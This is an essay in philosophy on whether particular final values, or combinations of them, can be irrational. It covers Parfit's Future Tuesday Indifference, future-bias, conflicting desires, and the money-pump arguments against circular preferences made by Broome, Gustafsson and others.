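Hubin observes that Parfit promises an irrational desire but only gives examples of irrational patterns of concern. A pattern of concern is a set of desires, each with a certain strength relative to the others. The man in Parfit's example wants to avoid pain on Wednesdays, which is a perfectly good desire that everyone shares, but he lacks a similar desire about Tuesdays. So even if Parfit is right about him, the irrationality may lie in a combination of attitudes rather than in any single final value. Hubin doesn't rest his case on this, because a Humean like him would want to defend the man's pattern of concern too.

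Hubin's main objection is that nothing is arbitrary except from some standpoint. The fact that a pain is mine and not yours may be arbitrary from the standpoint of morality, but it matters a great deal from the standpoint of prudence. Similarly, the day of the week is arbitrary from the standpoint of prudence, but not from the standpoint of what this man cares about. Hubin says Parfit has not shown that rationality obliges the man to take up the prudent standpoint, and he would require the same of any other outside standard. Even if the day seemed irrelevant from every standpoint but the man's own, it wouldn't follow that he had to adopt any of the others.

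The man can't justify his indifference to Tuesdays, but Hubin thinks the same is true of anyone with a basic pattern of concern, including those of us who care about all the days of the week. If the man tried to justify his indifference by saying that Tuesdays were special in some way, it would depend on a belief about Tuesdays and a wish to be indifferent to what happens on special days, so it would not be basic.

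Parfit has a better answer to this than Hubin allows. If asked why we care about pain next Tuesday, we can say that it will hurt as much as pain on any other day. This answer cites a feature of the pain, just as someone might say she reads a book because it is witty. Parfit holds that a person's reason for doing something is seldom that she wants to do it. The man himself considers how much pain will hurt when he plans for the other six days. He cares about pain, and he has no view about Tuesdays that would explain why the hurt should not count on that day.

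Whether this shows that he is irrational depends on what he thinks about his own preference, which Parfit leaves open. If he judges that he has every reason to avoid agony on Tuesday but prefers it all the same, he suffers from a form of *akrasia*, which even a Humean can call irrational. If he makes no judgement about reasons and just doesn't care, his attitudes don't obviously conflict, and Parfit needs the claim that the painfulness of an experience is a reason to avoid it whatever anyone thinks or wants. Hubin's request for a sense of "reason" in which this is true remains unanswered.

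### What happens when Tuesday comes

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) examines what it would be like to be a man with this indifference. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, reports that she finds two ways to fill in his psychology, and that he looks less irrational once we do.

We might suppose that his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is glad to have arranged an agonising operation for the next day, since it spares him a lesser pain on Wednesday. On Tuesday he is appalled and tries to get out of it. He knows on Monday that this will happen, so he has to make sure he can't escape. Street describes different stages of his life as being at war with each other, and Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. We may then wonder whether the man on Monday is wronging somebody else,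 and this thought gets mixed up with our sense that he is irrational.

Chappell sets this version aside as too complicated, but it is the closest to what Parfit wrote, since throughout every Tuesday Parfit's man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. It doesn't clearly excuse him either. Parfit stipulates that the man believes he will be just as much himself on Tuesday, so he can't plead that someone else will suffer. A man who stays out drinking on a Sunday night, knowing how he will feel at work, does the same thing in a milder form. He also leaves a later stage of himself to suffer, and people call him foolish without thinking he is two people.

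The other way to fill in the story is to suppose the man feels the same about Tuesdays all week, even on Tuesdays. Street calls people like this ideally coherent eccentrics. One of them, Indy, has a strange evolutionary history that gives him a weekly cycle, and during the part that happens to fall on Tuesdays he becomes detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the heat of coals. He books his operation for Tuesday, goes through it calmly and has no regrets on Wednesday. When we imagine him in this detail, it is no longer obvious that he is irrational.

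Chappell replies that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. He has the ordinary preference that his pains should come when he won't suffer from them. To test whether indifference to Tuesdays is irrational, we have to keep everything but the date the same. Chappell therefore proposes a man whose psychology doesn't vary through the week, and who cares about Tuesday as such. On a Tuesday that he mistook for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising for him as on any other day.

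Chappell then offers a choice that would tell the two men apart. It involves an experience machine, a device that can give a person any experience whatever:

- On Tuesday, the machine gives him the full experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it first makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

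A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell says, he only seemed reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. It is less effective against someone who thinks that a coherent person makes no mistake, however strange he is. Chappell says that genuine indifference to Tuesdays still seems as irrational as ever, but a Humean would expect it to seem that way, because the man is so unlike anyone we know. The choice also seems irrational partly because he will mind the pain when it comes. Strapped to the machine and convinced that it is Wednesday, he will desperately want it to stop. He seems most irrational in the versions of the story in which he will later object to what he has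 chosen, and least irrational in Indy's case, where he won't.

### The agony argument

Parfit later used a similar case to argue against every theory on which our reasons for acting depend on our desires. He calls these theories desire-based in *Rationality and Reasons*. According to them, a person has a reason to do something if it might fulfil one of her present desires, or if she would be motivated to do it after deliberating with knowledge of the relevant facts. According to value-based theories, her reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. The two kinds of theory usually imply the same reasons for acting, because people mostly want things that are worth having, so they differ only in unusual cases.

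Parfit describes one in *On What Matters*, the book on reasons and morality that he published in 2011. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, quotes it from a draft. A man knows that some future event will put him in agony. He has thought about it as carefully as anyone could, and he has no desire now to avoid it. The argument runs:

1. We all have a reason now to avoid future agony.
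2. On a desire-based theory, the man has such a reason only if avoiding the agony would serve some desire that he has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. He has no such desire.
4. So desire-based theories are false.

Parfit's example works only if the agony is in the future. He accepts that a sensation isn't agony unless the person having it strongly dislikes it, so while the man is in agony he will want it to stop, and a desire-based theory can explain his reason to stop it. But he may not care about it in advance, and Parfit says that these theories can appeal only to present desires. The example is harder for Humeans to dismiss than the more familiar objection that some people have no desire to be moral. Many Humeans accept that such people have no reason to be moral, but few want to say that a person might have no reason to avoid being tortured tomorrow.

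Michael Smith tried to answer for the Humeans by suggesting that ideal deliberation would leave a person with coherent and unified desires. The desires of a man who cares about agony on every day but Tuesday are less unified than ours, because he makes an arbitrary exception, so ideal deliberation would remove it. Parfit replies that Smith can't call the exception arbitrary. Doing so implies that falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about an ordeal, whereas being less painful is one. These are claims about which features of an ordeal give people reasons, and desire-based theories deny that there are any such reasons. Parfit seems right. If unity were enough, a man who was indifferent to agony on *every* future day would meet Smith's standard as well as we do.

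Sobel's simpler answer is that a desire-based theory should count future desires. He proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. When the man is in agony, his desire to escape it will give him a strong reason to do so, and by the principle he already has a reason to prevent it. The principle gives people a reason to allow beforehand for whatever they will care about, without prescribing what that should be.

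One might object that a man who doesn't care about his future desires has no more reason to accept this principle than to accept a principle about agony. Sobel answers that every desire-based theory contains some requirements that don't depend on what people want. For example, people should take the means to their ends whether or not they feel like it, and their preferences should be transitive, so that anyone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. The claim that desires give reasons also holds whatever a person wants. On a theory with the transfer principle, all our reasons still begin with concerns that we have no reason to have. If Parfit insists that such a theory shouldn't be called subjectivist, Sobel advises his allies to give up the name and keep the theory.

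Sobel admits that his principle is vague, and it has awkward consequences. If a kind woman learns that she will turn vicious and badly want to torture people, it is hard to believe that this gives her a reason to start collecting the equipment. Sobel sets such cases aside by considering only people whose present values don't oppose their future ones. But if that restriction became part of the principle, a fanatic whose values demanded that he suffer later would have no reason to avoid the suffering. Parfit can treat the two cases differently because he thinks that agony is worth avoiding and torture is not worth doing. Sobel notes that a narrower principle about avoiding agony would be enough to defeat Parfit's argument, but he expects something more general to lie behind it. If nothing did, he would have to explain why agony is special.

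Parfit's explanation of the reason to avoid agony is probably tidier. But Sobel has shown that a Humean can still criticize the man on Monday for ignoring what he himself will want on Tuesday.

### Four hours yesterday or one hour tomorrow

Most people have at least one preference that looks uncomfortably like the Tuesday man's. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) illustrates it with a case adapted from Parfit. You wake up in hospital with amnesia. The nurse has mixed up the records and knows only that you are one of two patients. One had four hours of surgery yesterday, and the other will have one hour tomorrow. Most people would rather be the first patient, whose surgery was longer but is already over. In Parfit's original, the surgery is painful and done without anaesthetic, and the figures are ten hours and one.

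Nearly everyone would prefer a long, painful operation that is already over to a short one still to come. Philosophers call this preference future-bias, or bias towards the future, and some think that a person who lacked it would have something wrong with her. Yet anyone who has it prefers the worse of two pains, and the only reason she can give is that the worse pain is in the past. That is a fact about when the pain occurs, just like the fact that a pain occurs on a Tuesday.

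The obvious defence is that it makes sense to care less about the past because we can't affect it. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, repeats Parfit's reply that if you were certain to be tortured this afternoon, you couldn't prevent that either, but you would still much rather it were over. Phillips also cites experiments by Latham and colleagues, who found that the belief that the past is practically irrelevant contributes to the bias, but that people remain biased even when they suppose they could affect the past.

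People also have the bias about some things and not others. Dougherty reports that the philosopher David Brink thinks he might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past, though he would not say the same of pain. People also tend not to have the bias about the pains of others who are far away. Brink suspects that we may be reacting to how unpleasant it is to anticipate pain, and that evolution may have given us the bias whether or not it is rational. In a study that Phillips describes, most people preferred ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future, but most did not prefer one favourite meal in the future to ten in the past. These differences suggest that people didn't arrive at the bias by deciding that the past matters less. They don't prove that it is irrational, since a defender could say that we should apply it more widely.

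Chappell (2007), in *Preferring Pains to be Past*, wonders whether people really prefer their pains to be past or only feel relief when something horrible is over. We can't choose what has already happened, so no choice we could actually face would reveal such a preference. Dougherty replies that we have many preferences about things we can't affect, such as that the First World War had not happened. He also argues that future-bias indirectly influences what people choose.

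### The cost of wanting pain to be over

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, gives an example in which the bias leaves someone with more pain. A woman goes into hospital on a Monday. She is equally likely to have the "early course", with four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, or the "late course", with three hours on Thursday. After any operation, she will forget for several days that she has had it. She is also averse to risk. Just as people pay for fire insurance even though the insurer expects to profit, she will always accept a little more expected pain to narrow the gap between the better outcome and the worse one.

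On Monday all the surgery is still to come, and the early course is worse because it means five hours of pain instead of three. Someone offers her a pill that will take 29 minutes off Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and add 31 minutes to it if she is on the late course. She takes the pill, which cuts the gap between the courses from two hours to one and adds one minute to her expected pain. Dougherty picks one minute for convenience, and the example works for whatever small increase she is willing to accept.

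By Wednesday the four-hour operation is in the past, if it happened at all, and she now cares very little about it, so she hopes she is on the early course. Someone offers her another pill, which will add 30 minutes to Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and take off 30 minutes if she is on the late one. It reduces the gap between the two courses without increasing her expected pain, so she takes it too.

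| Change in Thursday's pain | Monday's pill | Wednesday's pill | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | 29 minutes less | 30 minutes more | 1 minute more |
| Late course | 31 minutes more | 30 minutes less | 1 minute more |

She suffers for an extra minute whichever course she is on, and gains nothing by it. This happens even if she knows from the start that she will be offered both pills. She would do better to refuse both, but she decides about them on separate days, and each day she prefers to take that day's pill whatever she does about the other one. Dougherty calls her a "pain pump", after the money pumps that philosophers use to argue against circular preferences.

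The bias may not be to blame. The woman wouldn't have taken the pills if she had been indifferent to risk, so perhaps her aversion to risk is irrational. But then buying fire insurance from a company that makes a profit would seem irrational too. Perhaps the bias and the risk aversion are each acceptable and only their combination is irrational, though Dougherty can't see what would be special about it. Or perhaps she is rational but unlucky, because she can't bind herself on Monday to refuse the pill on Wednesday. People's preferences often change without any irrationality, as when a young liberal becomes a middle-aged conservative.

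Dougherty thinks that this last comparison fails. The conservative no longer endorses the views of his youth, whereas the woman endorses both sets of preferences, each as the right one to have on its day. He concludes, "somewhat hesitantly", that the bias is irrational. He concedes that the argument would be much weaker if the woman on Monday and the woman on Wednesday were different agents, since nobody has to make her preferences fit someone else's. The same issue came up with Street's version of the Tuesday man, who was in conflict with himself.

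Dougherty's later argument doesn't depend on aversion to risk. Victoria counts five hours of past pain or pleasure as equal to one hour in the future. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend an hour of the next afternoon sunbathing or mowing the lawn. She values a tidy lawn at 15 units, an hour of mowing at −10 and an hour of sunbathing at 10. Mowing would give her a total of 5 and sunbathing 10, so she sunbathes. Once the hour is over, she values the sunbathing at only 2 and would value past mowing at −2, but she still values a tidy lawn at 15. Mowing would now have a total value of 13, compared with 2 for sunbathing, so she wishes she had mowed the lawn, although she has learnt nothing new about either option.

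On another weekend she volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank. She hates the work, and decides that five hours of it will be a fair contribution. Once she has done the five hours, they matter to her no more than one hour of future pain, so she starts to wonder whether she has done enough, and keeps working. Dougherty thinks it is irrational for her to trade pain against other goods at a different rate just because time has passed.

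A defender of the bias could say that Victoria is wrong, at the riverbank, to measure her contribution by how much she now minds it. The five hours were as unpleasant as she expected, and she can acknowledge this while being glad they are over. Her regret about the lawn is harder to explain away, but it does her little harm. Dougherty accepts that many people will be more confident that the bias is rational than that his premises are true, and he doesn't expect any single argument to settle the matter. He hopes several arguments together will reduce their confidence.

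### Is there anything to assess?

Phillips thinks both sides are wrong, because preferences of this kind are neither rational nor irrational. According to Phillips, we can assess a preference only if the person who has it could in principle represent both alternatives, with all the features that matter to her, and compare them on that basis. Suppose a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a fairly pleasant one in your future. To prefer the future holiday *because* it is in the future, you have to think of the other one as past. But to judge how enjoyable the past holiday was, you have to imagine it from the inside, which means imagining it as present, and you can't coherently represent one holiday as both past and present.

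Comparing two whole lives from the outside, one with the wonderful holiday and one with the pleasant holiday, doesn't avoid this problem, because it leaves out which holiday is over. Nor does it help to imagine being yourself today with memories of a wonderful holiday. You would then be comparing a memory with a holiday, and the magician is offering a holiday that you really had, even if you have forgotten it.

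Many philosophers believe that it is irrational to care less about a pain because it is further in the future, but rational to care less about a pain because it is in the past. Parfit made it hard to hold both views, and the asymmetry has long been a puzzle. If Phillips is right that caring less about past pain can't be assessed as rational or irrational, there is no asymmetry to explain.

The argument depends on equating imagining how a pain felt with representing it as happening now, which is doubtful. Someone leaving the dentist can vividly recall what the drill felt like while thinking, with relief, that it is over. We also have to imagine future pains from the inside, so the same reasoning would seem to put the Tuesday man's preference beyond assessment. Phillips allows that we can instead understand a preference for nearer pleasures by looking at what people choose. But the Tuesday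 man and the woman who takes the pills make choices too.

### What the intuition about Tuesdays can support

Most people think that the Tuesday man is irrational, and that they are not irrational to hope that the long operation is over. If they are right on both counts, it can't always be irrational to prefer the worse of two pains because of when it happens. Parfit's principle can then be true only if being in the past is a reason to care less about a pain, and anyone who defends it that way has to explain why being on a Tuesday is not. If they are wrong about the operation, as Dougherty thinks, then a preference can seem obviously rational to almost everyone and still be irrational. That should make us less sure of our first reactions to cases like the Tuesday man's, though it is not an argument that he is rational.

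One difference between the two cases might justify the common view. The Tuesday man will have to go through the agony he prefers, and he will mind it when it comes, whereas nobody will have to go through yesterday's operation again. This suggests a more modest principle, that it is irrational not to care about agony which one will have to undergo and will then desperately want to stop. The principle applies to Parfit's man, and to the man who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away if he cares too little. It doesn't apply to Indy, who won't mind the agony, or to the altruist, who will never feel the suffering of the people beyond the mile. Anyone who thinks the altruist is irrational has to say that a stranger's suffering gives him a reason to care, which many Humeans would deny.

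A value-based theorist can accept the modest principle because agony is worth avoiding, and a Humean like Sobel can accept it because the man's future desires count. So the case doesn't favor either view. Hubin would still ask why anyone has to care about their future desires, but his question applies to other Humeans as well as to Parfit.

Unlike the Tuesday man, the grass counter never wishes he had spent his afternoons differently, and he isn't choosing more of something he will hate. To show that he is making a mistake, a critic would have to argue that knowing how many blades of grass are in a park square isn't worth wanting, even for someone who will never regret wanting it.

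## When are a person's final values inconsistent with each other?

Someone who finds nothing wrong with any of a person's final values individually may still object to how they fit together, and many Humeans would accept such an objection. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think only that no preference can be irrational, from moderate Humeans, who agree about individual preferences but add that a person cannot rationally have certain sets of them together. If the moderates are right, a critic could show that somebody's preferences are irrational without having to claim that anything is worth wanting.

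People call a person's values inconsistent for several different reasons. The person may want two things but have time for only one. They may want something and also its opposite. Or they may prefer home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home.

### One free afternoon

In *Norms for pure desire*, Verdejo (2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman wants both to play basketball and to finish a chapter today, and he knows he can't do both. He thinks such conflicts occur countless times in a rational person's life.

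Bratman wants to play basketball and to finish a chapter, and he knows he has time for only one this afternoon. At least one want will go unfulfilled, but that doesn't make it a mistake, just as a wish for rain isn't a mistake when no rain falls. With a second free afternoon, he could do both without changing his mind about anything. Verdejo adds that nothing in the idea of playing basketball excludes finishing a chapter. The two wants conflict only because of what Bratman knows about his day.

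He doesn't have to drop one of the wants, even though he might well be more content without the frustration. If he stopped wanting to play, he would have nothing to gain from arranging a game for tomorrow. And nobody would tell a mother who can afford to send only one of her children to summer camp that she ought to stop wanting to send the other.

Bratman says that he would, however, be guilty of a kind of inconsistency if he *planned* to do both. A person can also go wrong in ranking things that compete, as many would say of the man who puts his tidy garden before his children's well-being, but they would be objecting to his priorities rather than to an inconsistency. Everyone has to divide time and money among their final values unless they have only one, like Miles's stamp collector.

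### Leave and remain

Verdejo's own example is Theresa, whom people admire for her knowledge of politics. She sincerely says that she wants Britain to leave the European Union and also that she wants it to remain. She has convincing reasons for each, but her friends have stopped taking her seriously on the subject. Unlike Bratman, she couldn't satisfy both desires if she had more time. Patricia Marino calls such desires "essentially conflicting", because there is no possible world in which both come true.

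Verdejo thinks that a rational person ought not to desire something and its opposite at the same time. She may still change her mind from one year to the next, and if she does have both desires at once, she is less than fully rational only in that respect and may be rational on the whole. His argument starts from what it takes to have a desire at all. If someone says she wants a wall to be green but won't say she wants it to be coloured, either she doesn't understand what she is saying or she doesn't really want the wall to be green. Verdejo concludes that people must respect what their desires obviously imply, much as they must with their beliefs.

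The argument works better for the wall than for Theresa. She knows that Britain can't both leave and remain, which is presumably why she feels torn. Someone who didn't know this would want both without feeling torn.

Neil Sinhababu says that if you want to stay single but also want to marry George Clooney, there is nothing wrong with you, and thinking about it won't make either desire go away. Verdejo replies that if Clooney proposed and you told him that you wanted to marry him and also wanted not to, he would hardly find this reasonable. Verdejo thinks a rational person would say she didn't know what she wanted. He also points out that if one person wanted the marriage and another wanted it not to happen, they would be disagreeing about whether it was desirable. He thinks a fully rational person does not disagree with herself in this way.

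These replies aren't very strong. Hearing that you want both doesn't help Clooney, who needs a decision, but it may still be an accurate account of how you feel. And two people disagree about a marriage if one is in favour of it on balance and the other is against, not just because one sees something attractive in it and the other sees something unattractive. Much therefore depends on what we mean by "want". Nobody can coherently prefer marrying to not marrying, all things considered, and also prefer the reverse. But if wanting something only means being drawn to it, people are often drawn both ways, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that.

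It is also hard to find a case where both opposed wants are *final* values. Verdejo supposes that you love Clooney but object to marriage as an institution, and observes that your two desires may then be instrumental. You want to marry him in order to be close to him, and you want not to marry him in order to stay out of an institution you dislike. These aims merely compete, as basketball and the chapter do, and you could achieve both by living with Clooney unmarried. Theresa, too, presumably has further reasons for wanting to leave and for wanting to remain. To have contradictory final values, she would have to want Britain to leave and also want it to remain, each for its own sake. Perhaps someone could have such values, but ordinary ambivalence doesn't show that anyone does.

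### Three swaps and three dollars

Broome describes a man called Maurice whose preferences are circular. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers to stay at home. He prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and he prefers going mountaineering to staying at home. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer staying at home to going mountaineering.

Suppose Maurice is due to stay at home and is willing to pay $1 to exchange any of these holidays for one he prefers. He pays $1 to go mountaineering, another $1 to exchange mountaineering for Rome, and a third to exchange Rome for home. He is now back where he started and $3 poorer, and since he still prefers mountaineering to staying at home, he could begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that circular preferences are irrational.

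A person can have circular preferences even if no single one of them is foolish. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who drinks coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each of those pairs she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

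Gustafsson also mentions people who compare options on three criteria and prefer whichever option does better on at least two. Imagine a woman who cares about pay, interesting work and free time, each for its own sake, and who ranks three jobs like this:

| | Pay | Interest | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | best | middle | worst |
| School | middle | worst | best |
| Museum | worst | best | middle |

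The bank job has better pay and more interesting work than the school job, the school job has better pay and more free time than the museum job, and the museum job has more interesting work and more free time than the bank job. Her preferences go in a circle because of how she combines these three values. If this is irrational, then a person can have irrational preferences even though nobody would find fault with any of her final values.

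### Could Maurice see it coming?

One objection is that Maurice would pay for all three swaps only if he failed to think ahead. If he knows which offers are coming, he can work backwards from the last one. Once he had the trip to Rome, he would pay to exchange it for staying at home, so giving up the mountains for Rome would leave him at home with $3 less. He prefers mountaineering to that, so he will refuse to swap it for Rome. He therefore pays only $1, and gets something he prefers to what he had.

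Gustafsson accepts this objection to the familiar pump, but he describes another that works on people with foresight. He and Wlodek Rabinowicz had published it in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Maurice again starts with a free stay at home. He knows that he will get the following offers in this order, and that accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. He can pay $1 and stay at home.
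2. He can go to Rome instead, at no charge.
3. He can go mountaineering instead, at no charge.

If he refuses all three, he stays at home and pays nothing. Maurice works backwards as before. He would accept the third offer, because he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. So when he gets the second offer, he is really choosing between Rome and mountaineering, and he would choose Rome. If he refuses the first offer, then, he will end up in Rome. He would rather pay $1 to stay at home, so he accepts the first offer, even though he could have stayed at home for nothing.

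Earlier money pumps of this kind relied on the doubtful assumption that Maurice would still trust himself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. This one doesn't, because at each step the offer he would accept ends the trading. Maurice's preferences also stay the same throughout, unlike those of the woman in Dougherty's hospital example, whose preferences changed so that on Wednesday she undid the choice she had made on Monday.

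Maurice might object that he could never really have stayed at home for free, since he knew he would not refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that Maurice is right to pay, given his preferences, but criticises the preferences themselves. He says the only reason Maurice can't rely on himself to refuse the later offers is that his preferences go in a circle.

### Is it irrational to be exploitable?

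Maurice may never meet anyone who makes him these offers, and being easy to exploit is not obviously a failure of reason, since trusting people are easy to exploit too. Gustafsson replies that losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational, but that Maurice knows everything the exploiter knows. The argument also doesn't depend on money. If Maurice didn't care about money, he could give it away without being irrational, but the exploiter could then ask for something he did care about.

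Gustafsson uses a general principle to infer irrationality from the loss. If a combination of preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then it is irrational to have that combination in any situation. One such requirement is not to knowingly pay an exploiter for what one could have kept for free. A sceptic could reject the principle and say that Maurice's preferences are harmless as long as nobody exploits them, but we don't say this about beliefs. Someone with contradictory beliefs about a remote island is inconsistent even if he never goes there. The comparison helps Gustafsson, though it also suggests that the loss of money only illustrates a fault the preferences already had. If Maurice could choose among all three holidays at once, he would pay nothing, but whichever he chose, he would prefer one of the others.

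Other critics object that money-pump arguments would make it irrational even to prefer more money to less. Suppose an exploiter offers a man more and more money in an endless series of trades, on the condition that he will lose it all and a little more if he never stops. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every trade and so end up with a loss. Gustafsson replies that the man can't be bound to accept every trade, because if he were bound to accept all the later ones, he could foresee the loss and would do better to refuse the first. But wherever he stops, he could have had more by going on a little longer, so Gustafsson counts only paying an exploiter as a sign of irrationality, and not missing out on a benefit.

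Maurice could also be resolute, deciding at the outset to refuse every offer and then keeping to that decision. But if he still prefers mountaineering when the third offer comes, Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational for him to act against that preference. And if he avoids the problem by changing his preferences, he has conceded that something was wrong with them.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to an assumption behind these replies. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still bring about. The post takes this to mean that people have no memory, which isn't quite right, because Maurice can remember his past opportunities even if they don't matter to what he chooses now. But they might matter to him. He might want, for its own sake, to stick to his plans or not to let anyone turn him into a money pump,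 and then he could consistently turn the offers down.

Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake. Once the chance of a free stay at home is gone, it is a sunk cost, and Maurice has no reason to let it influence him. Gustafsson acknowledges that this substantially restricts what people may rationally prefer. So he defends a rule about how preferences must fit together by claiming that certain final values are irrational. A moderate Humean who wants to use his argument against Maurice can't accept that claim.

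### Two ways of staying at home

Maurice's explanation of his preferences, set out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024), would make them much less strange. He prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, whereas he doesn't think it would be cowardly to choose Rome, since going there is a cultured thing to do.

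For Maurice, then, there are two ways of staying at home. He can stay at home when he could have gone to Rome, which is pleasant, or he can stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, which is shameful. From best to worst, his preferences are:

1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down mountaineering

Once we describe what he cares about in this way, the circle disappears.

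People often have good reason to redescribe their options like this. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats an example of Amartya Sen's. A friend lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You would take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples you would take the small one out of politeness. Nobody would call you irrational, because you care about not leaving your friend the small apple, though your preferences would look circular if you cared only about the fruit.

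Filipović gives the example of Herb, who is buying shares and wants only a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the thought of buying Fiat when he could have bought Renault but hates the thought of buying it when he could have bought Volkswagen. His preferences seem plainly irrational. But Herb, too, can say that buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen and buying Fiat instead of Renault are different outcomes, and then his preferences aren't circular either. Anyone with circular preferences could do the same, because for any three options *A*, *B* and *C*, a person can distinguish getting *A* when the alternative was *B* from getting *A* when the alternative was *C*.

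### Why Broome thinks the moderate Humean must give way

Broome uses this problem to argue that moderate Humeanism is unstable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moderate Humean thinks that rationality rules out circular preferences, but doesn't rule out any preference on its own.
2. Whether someone's preferences are circular depends on which outcomes count as the same.
3. If people may treat any two outcomes as different, they can redescribe every circle so that it disappears. The requirement of transitivity then forbids nothing.
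4. So there must be a limit. Either certain outcomes count as the same in spite of the differences between them, or they count as different but rationality requires people to be indifferent between them.
5. Either way, a person can't rationally have a preference between those outcomes, whatever else she prefers.
6. A Humean can't accept this, because she thinks that people may prefer anything to anything else so long as their preferences are consistent.
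7. So the moderate Humean has to become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

Broome holds that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Herb's two ways of buying Fiat bring the same return, so they count as the same outcome, and his preferences are circular after all. Maurice's preferences may not be. If turning down the mountains really would be cowardly, staying at home is worse when he does it instead of mountaineering, and he can rationally treat it as a different outcome from staying at home when mountaineering isn't an option.

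If the argument is sound, it refutes the claim that no preference is irrational in itself, but it shows only that people must be indifferent between *some* outcomes. It doesn't show that they must prefer the scratching of a finger to the destruction of the world, or that the grass counter should care about something else. To show anything like that, a critic would need an account of which differences between outcomes matter.

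Filipović shows how hard it is to say when outcomes count as different. Suppose that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. He knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so if he had just refused to climb one. Broome would say that this makes staying at home a different outcome if it makes it worse. But it is hard to judge whether it does without first deciding whether it is rational for Maurice to let the silliness matter. If a feeling of silliness is enough to make an outcome different, Filipović asks, why isn't Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen?

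### A choice that Maurice can never face

Dreier defends the moderate Humean in *Rational preference*. He thinks Broome's restrictions are too severe, and that Maurice's preferences can be rational as long as they depend on something Maurice cares about. To find out whether they do, Dreier asks him to compare mountaineering with staying at home *after turning down Rome*.

Maurice could never actually choose between mountaineering and staying at home without the shame, because staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering. But he can imagine both and ask himself which he would like better. Filipović calls the answer a non-practical preference. If Maurice would prefer staying at home without the shame, his preferences form a consistent ranking. They are irrational if he would not, if he never noticed the circle in his preferences, or if he noticed it but didn't care about the difference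 between the two ways of staying at home. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, without Dreier telling Maurice what he may care about.

Mamou argues that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she is sensitive to an old rivalry between Italy and her own country and feels homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Nothing here suggests that she would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering, so she may fail Dreier's test, yet her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's.

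Alanis is just like Mauricette, except that she would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go skiing, because she would be so relieved not to be homesick. She therefore passes the test. But Mamou thinks this doesn't justify her preferences, because her feelings about going to Rome when she could have stayed at home explain them, and the test doesn't cover those feelings.

Dreier could probably deal with both Mauricette and Alanis by asking about the option they each divide in two. Both distinguish a spoilt visit to Rome, when they could have stayed at home, from a lovely one, when the alternative was the mountains. He should ask whether they prefer the lovely visit to staying at home, and both presumably do. Mamou considers a broader change, in which a person would have to check every imaginary comparison of this kind. He objects that this asks far too much of people and puts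 the burden of proof on Maurice when it should be on his critic. But Maurice wouldn't have to check anything until someone accused him of having circular preferences, and then a single question about his reasons might be enough.

Filipović's objection, that Herb can also pass the test, is harder to answer. If Herb is asked to compare Volkswagen with Fiat-when-the-alternative-was-Renault, he will say he prefers Fiat, and he can respond to any further questions the same way. His preferences seem just as circular as before, yet Dreier has to call them rational.

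A Humean might accept this verdict. If Herb truly cares which shares he has turned down, then a higher return isn't all he wants, and he is much like the grass counter, whose concerns are peculiar but not inconsistent. Other people still fail the test. The coffee drinker wants sweetness and wants to cut down on sugar, but she doesn't care which cups she has turned down, so she can't honestly say that a cup with one lump is a different outcome when the alternative has three. The woman with the three job offers could avoid inconsistency only by caring, for its own sake, about which jobs she had refused.

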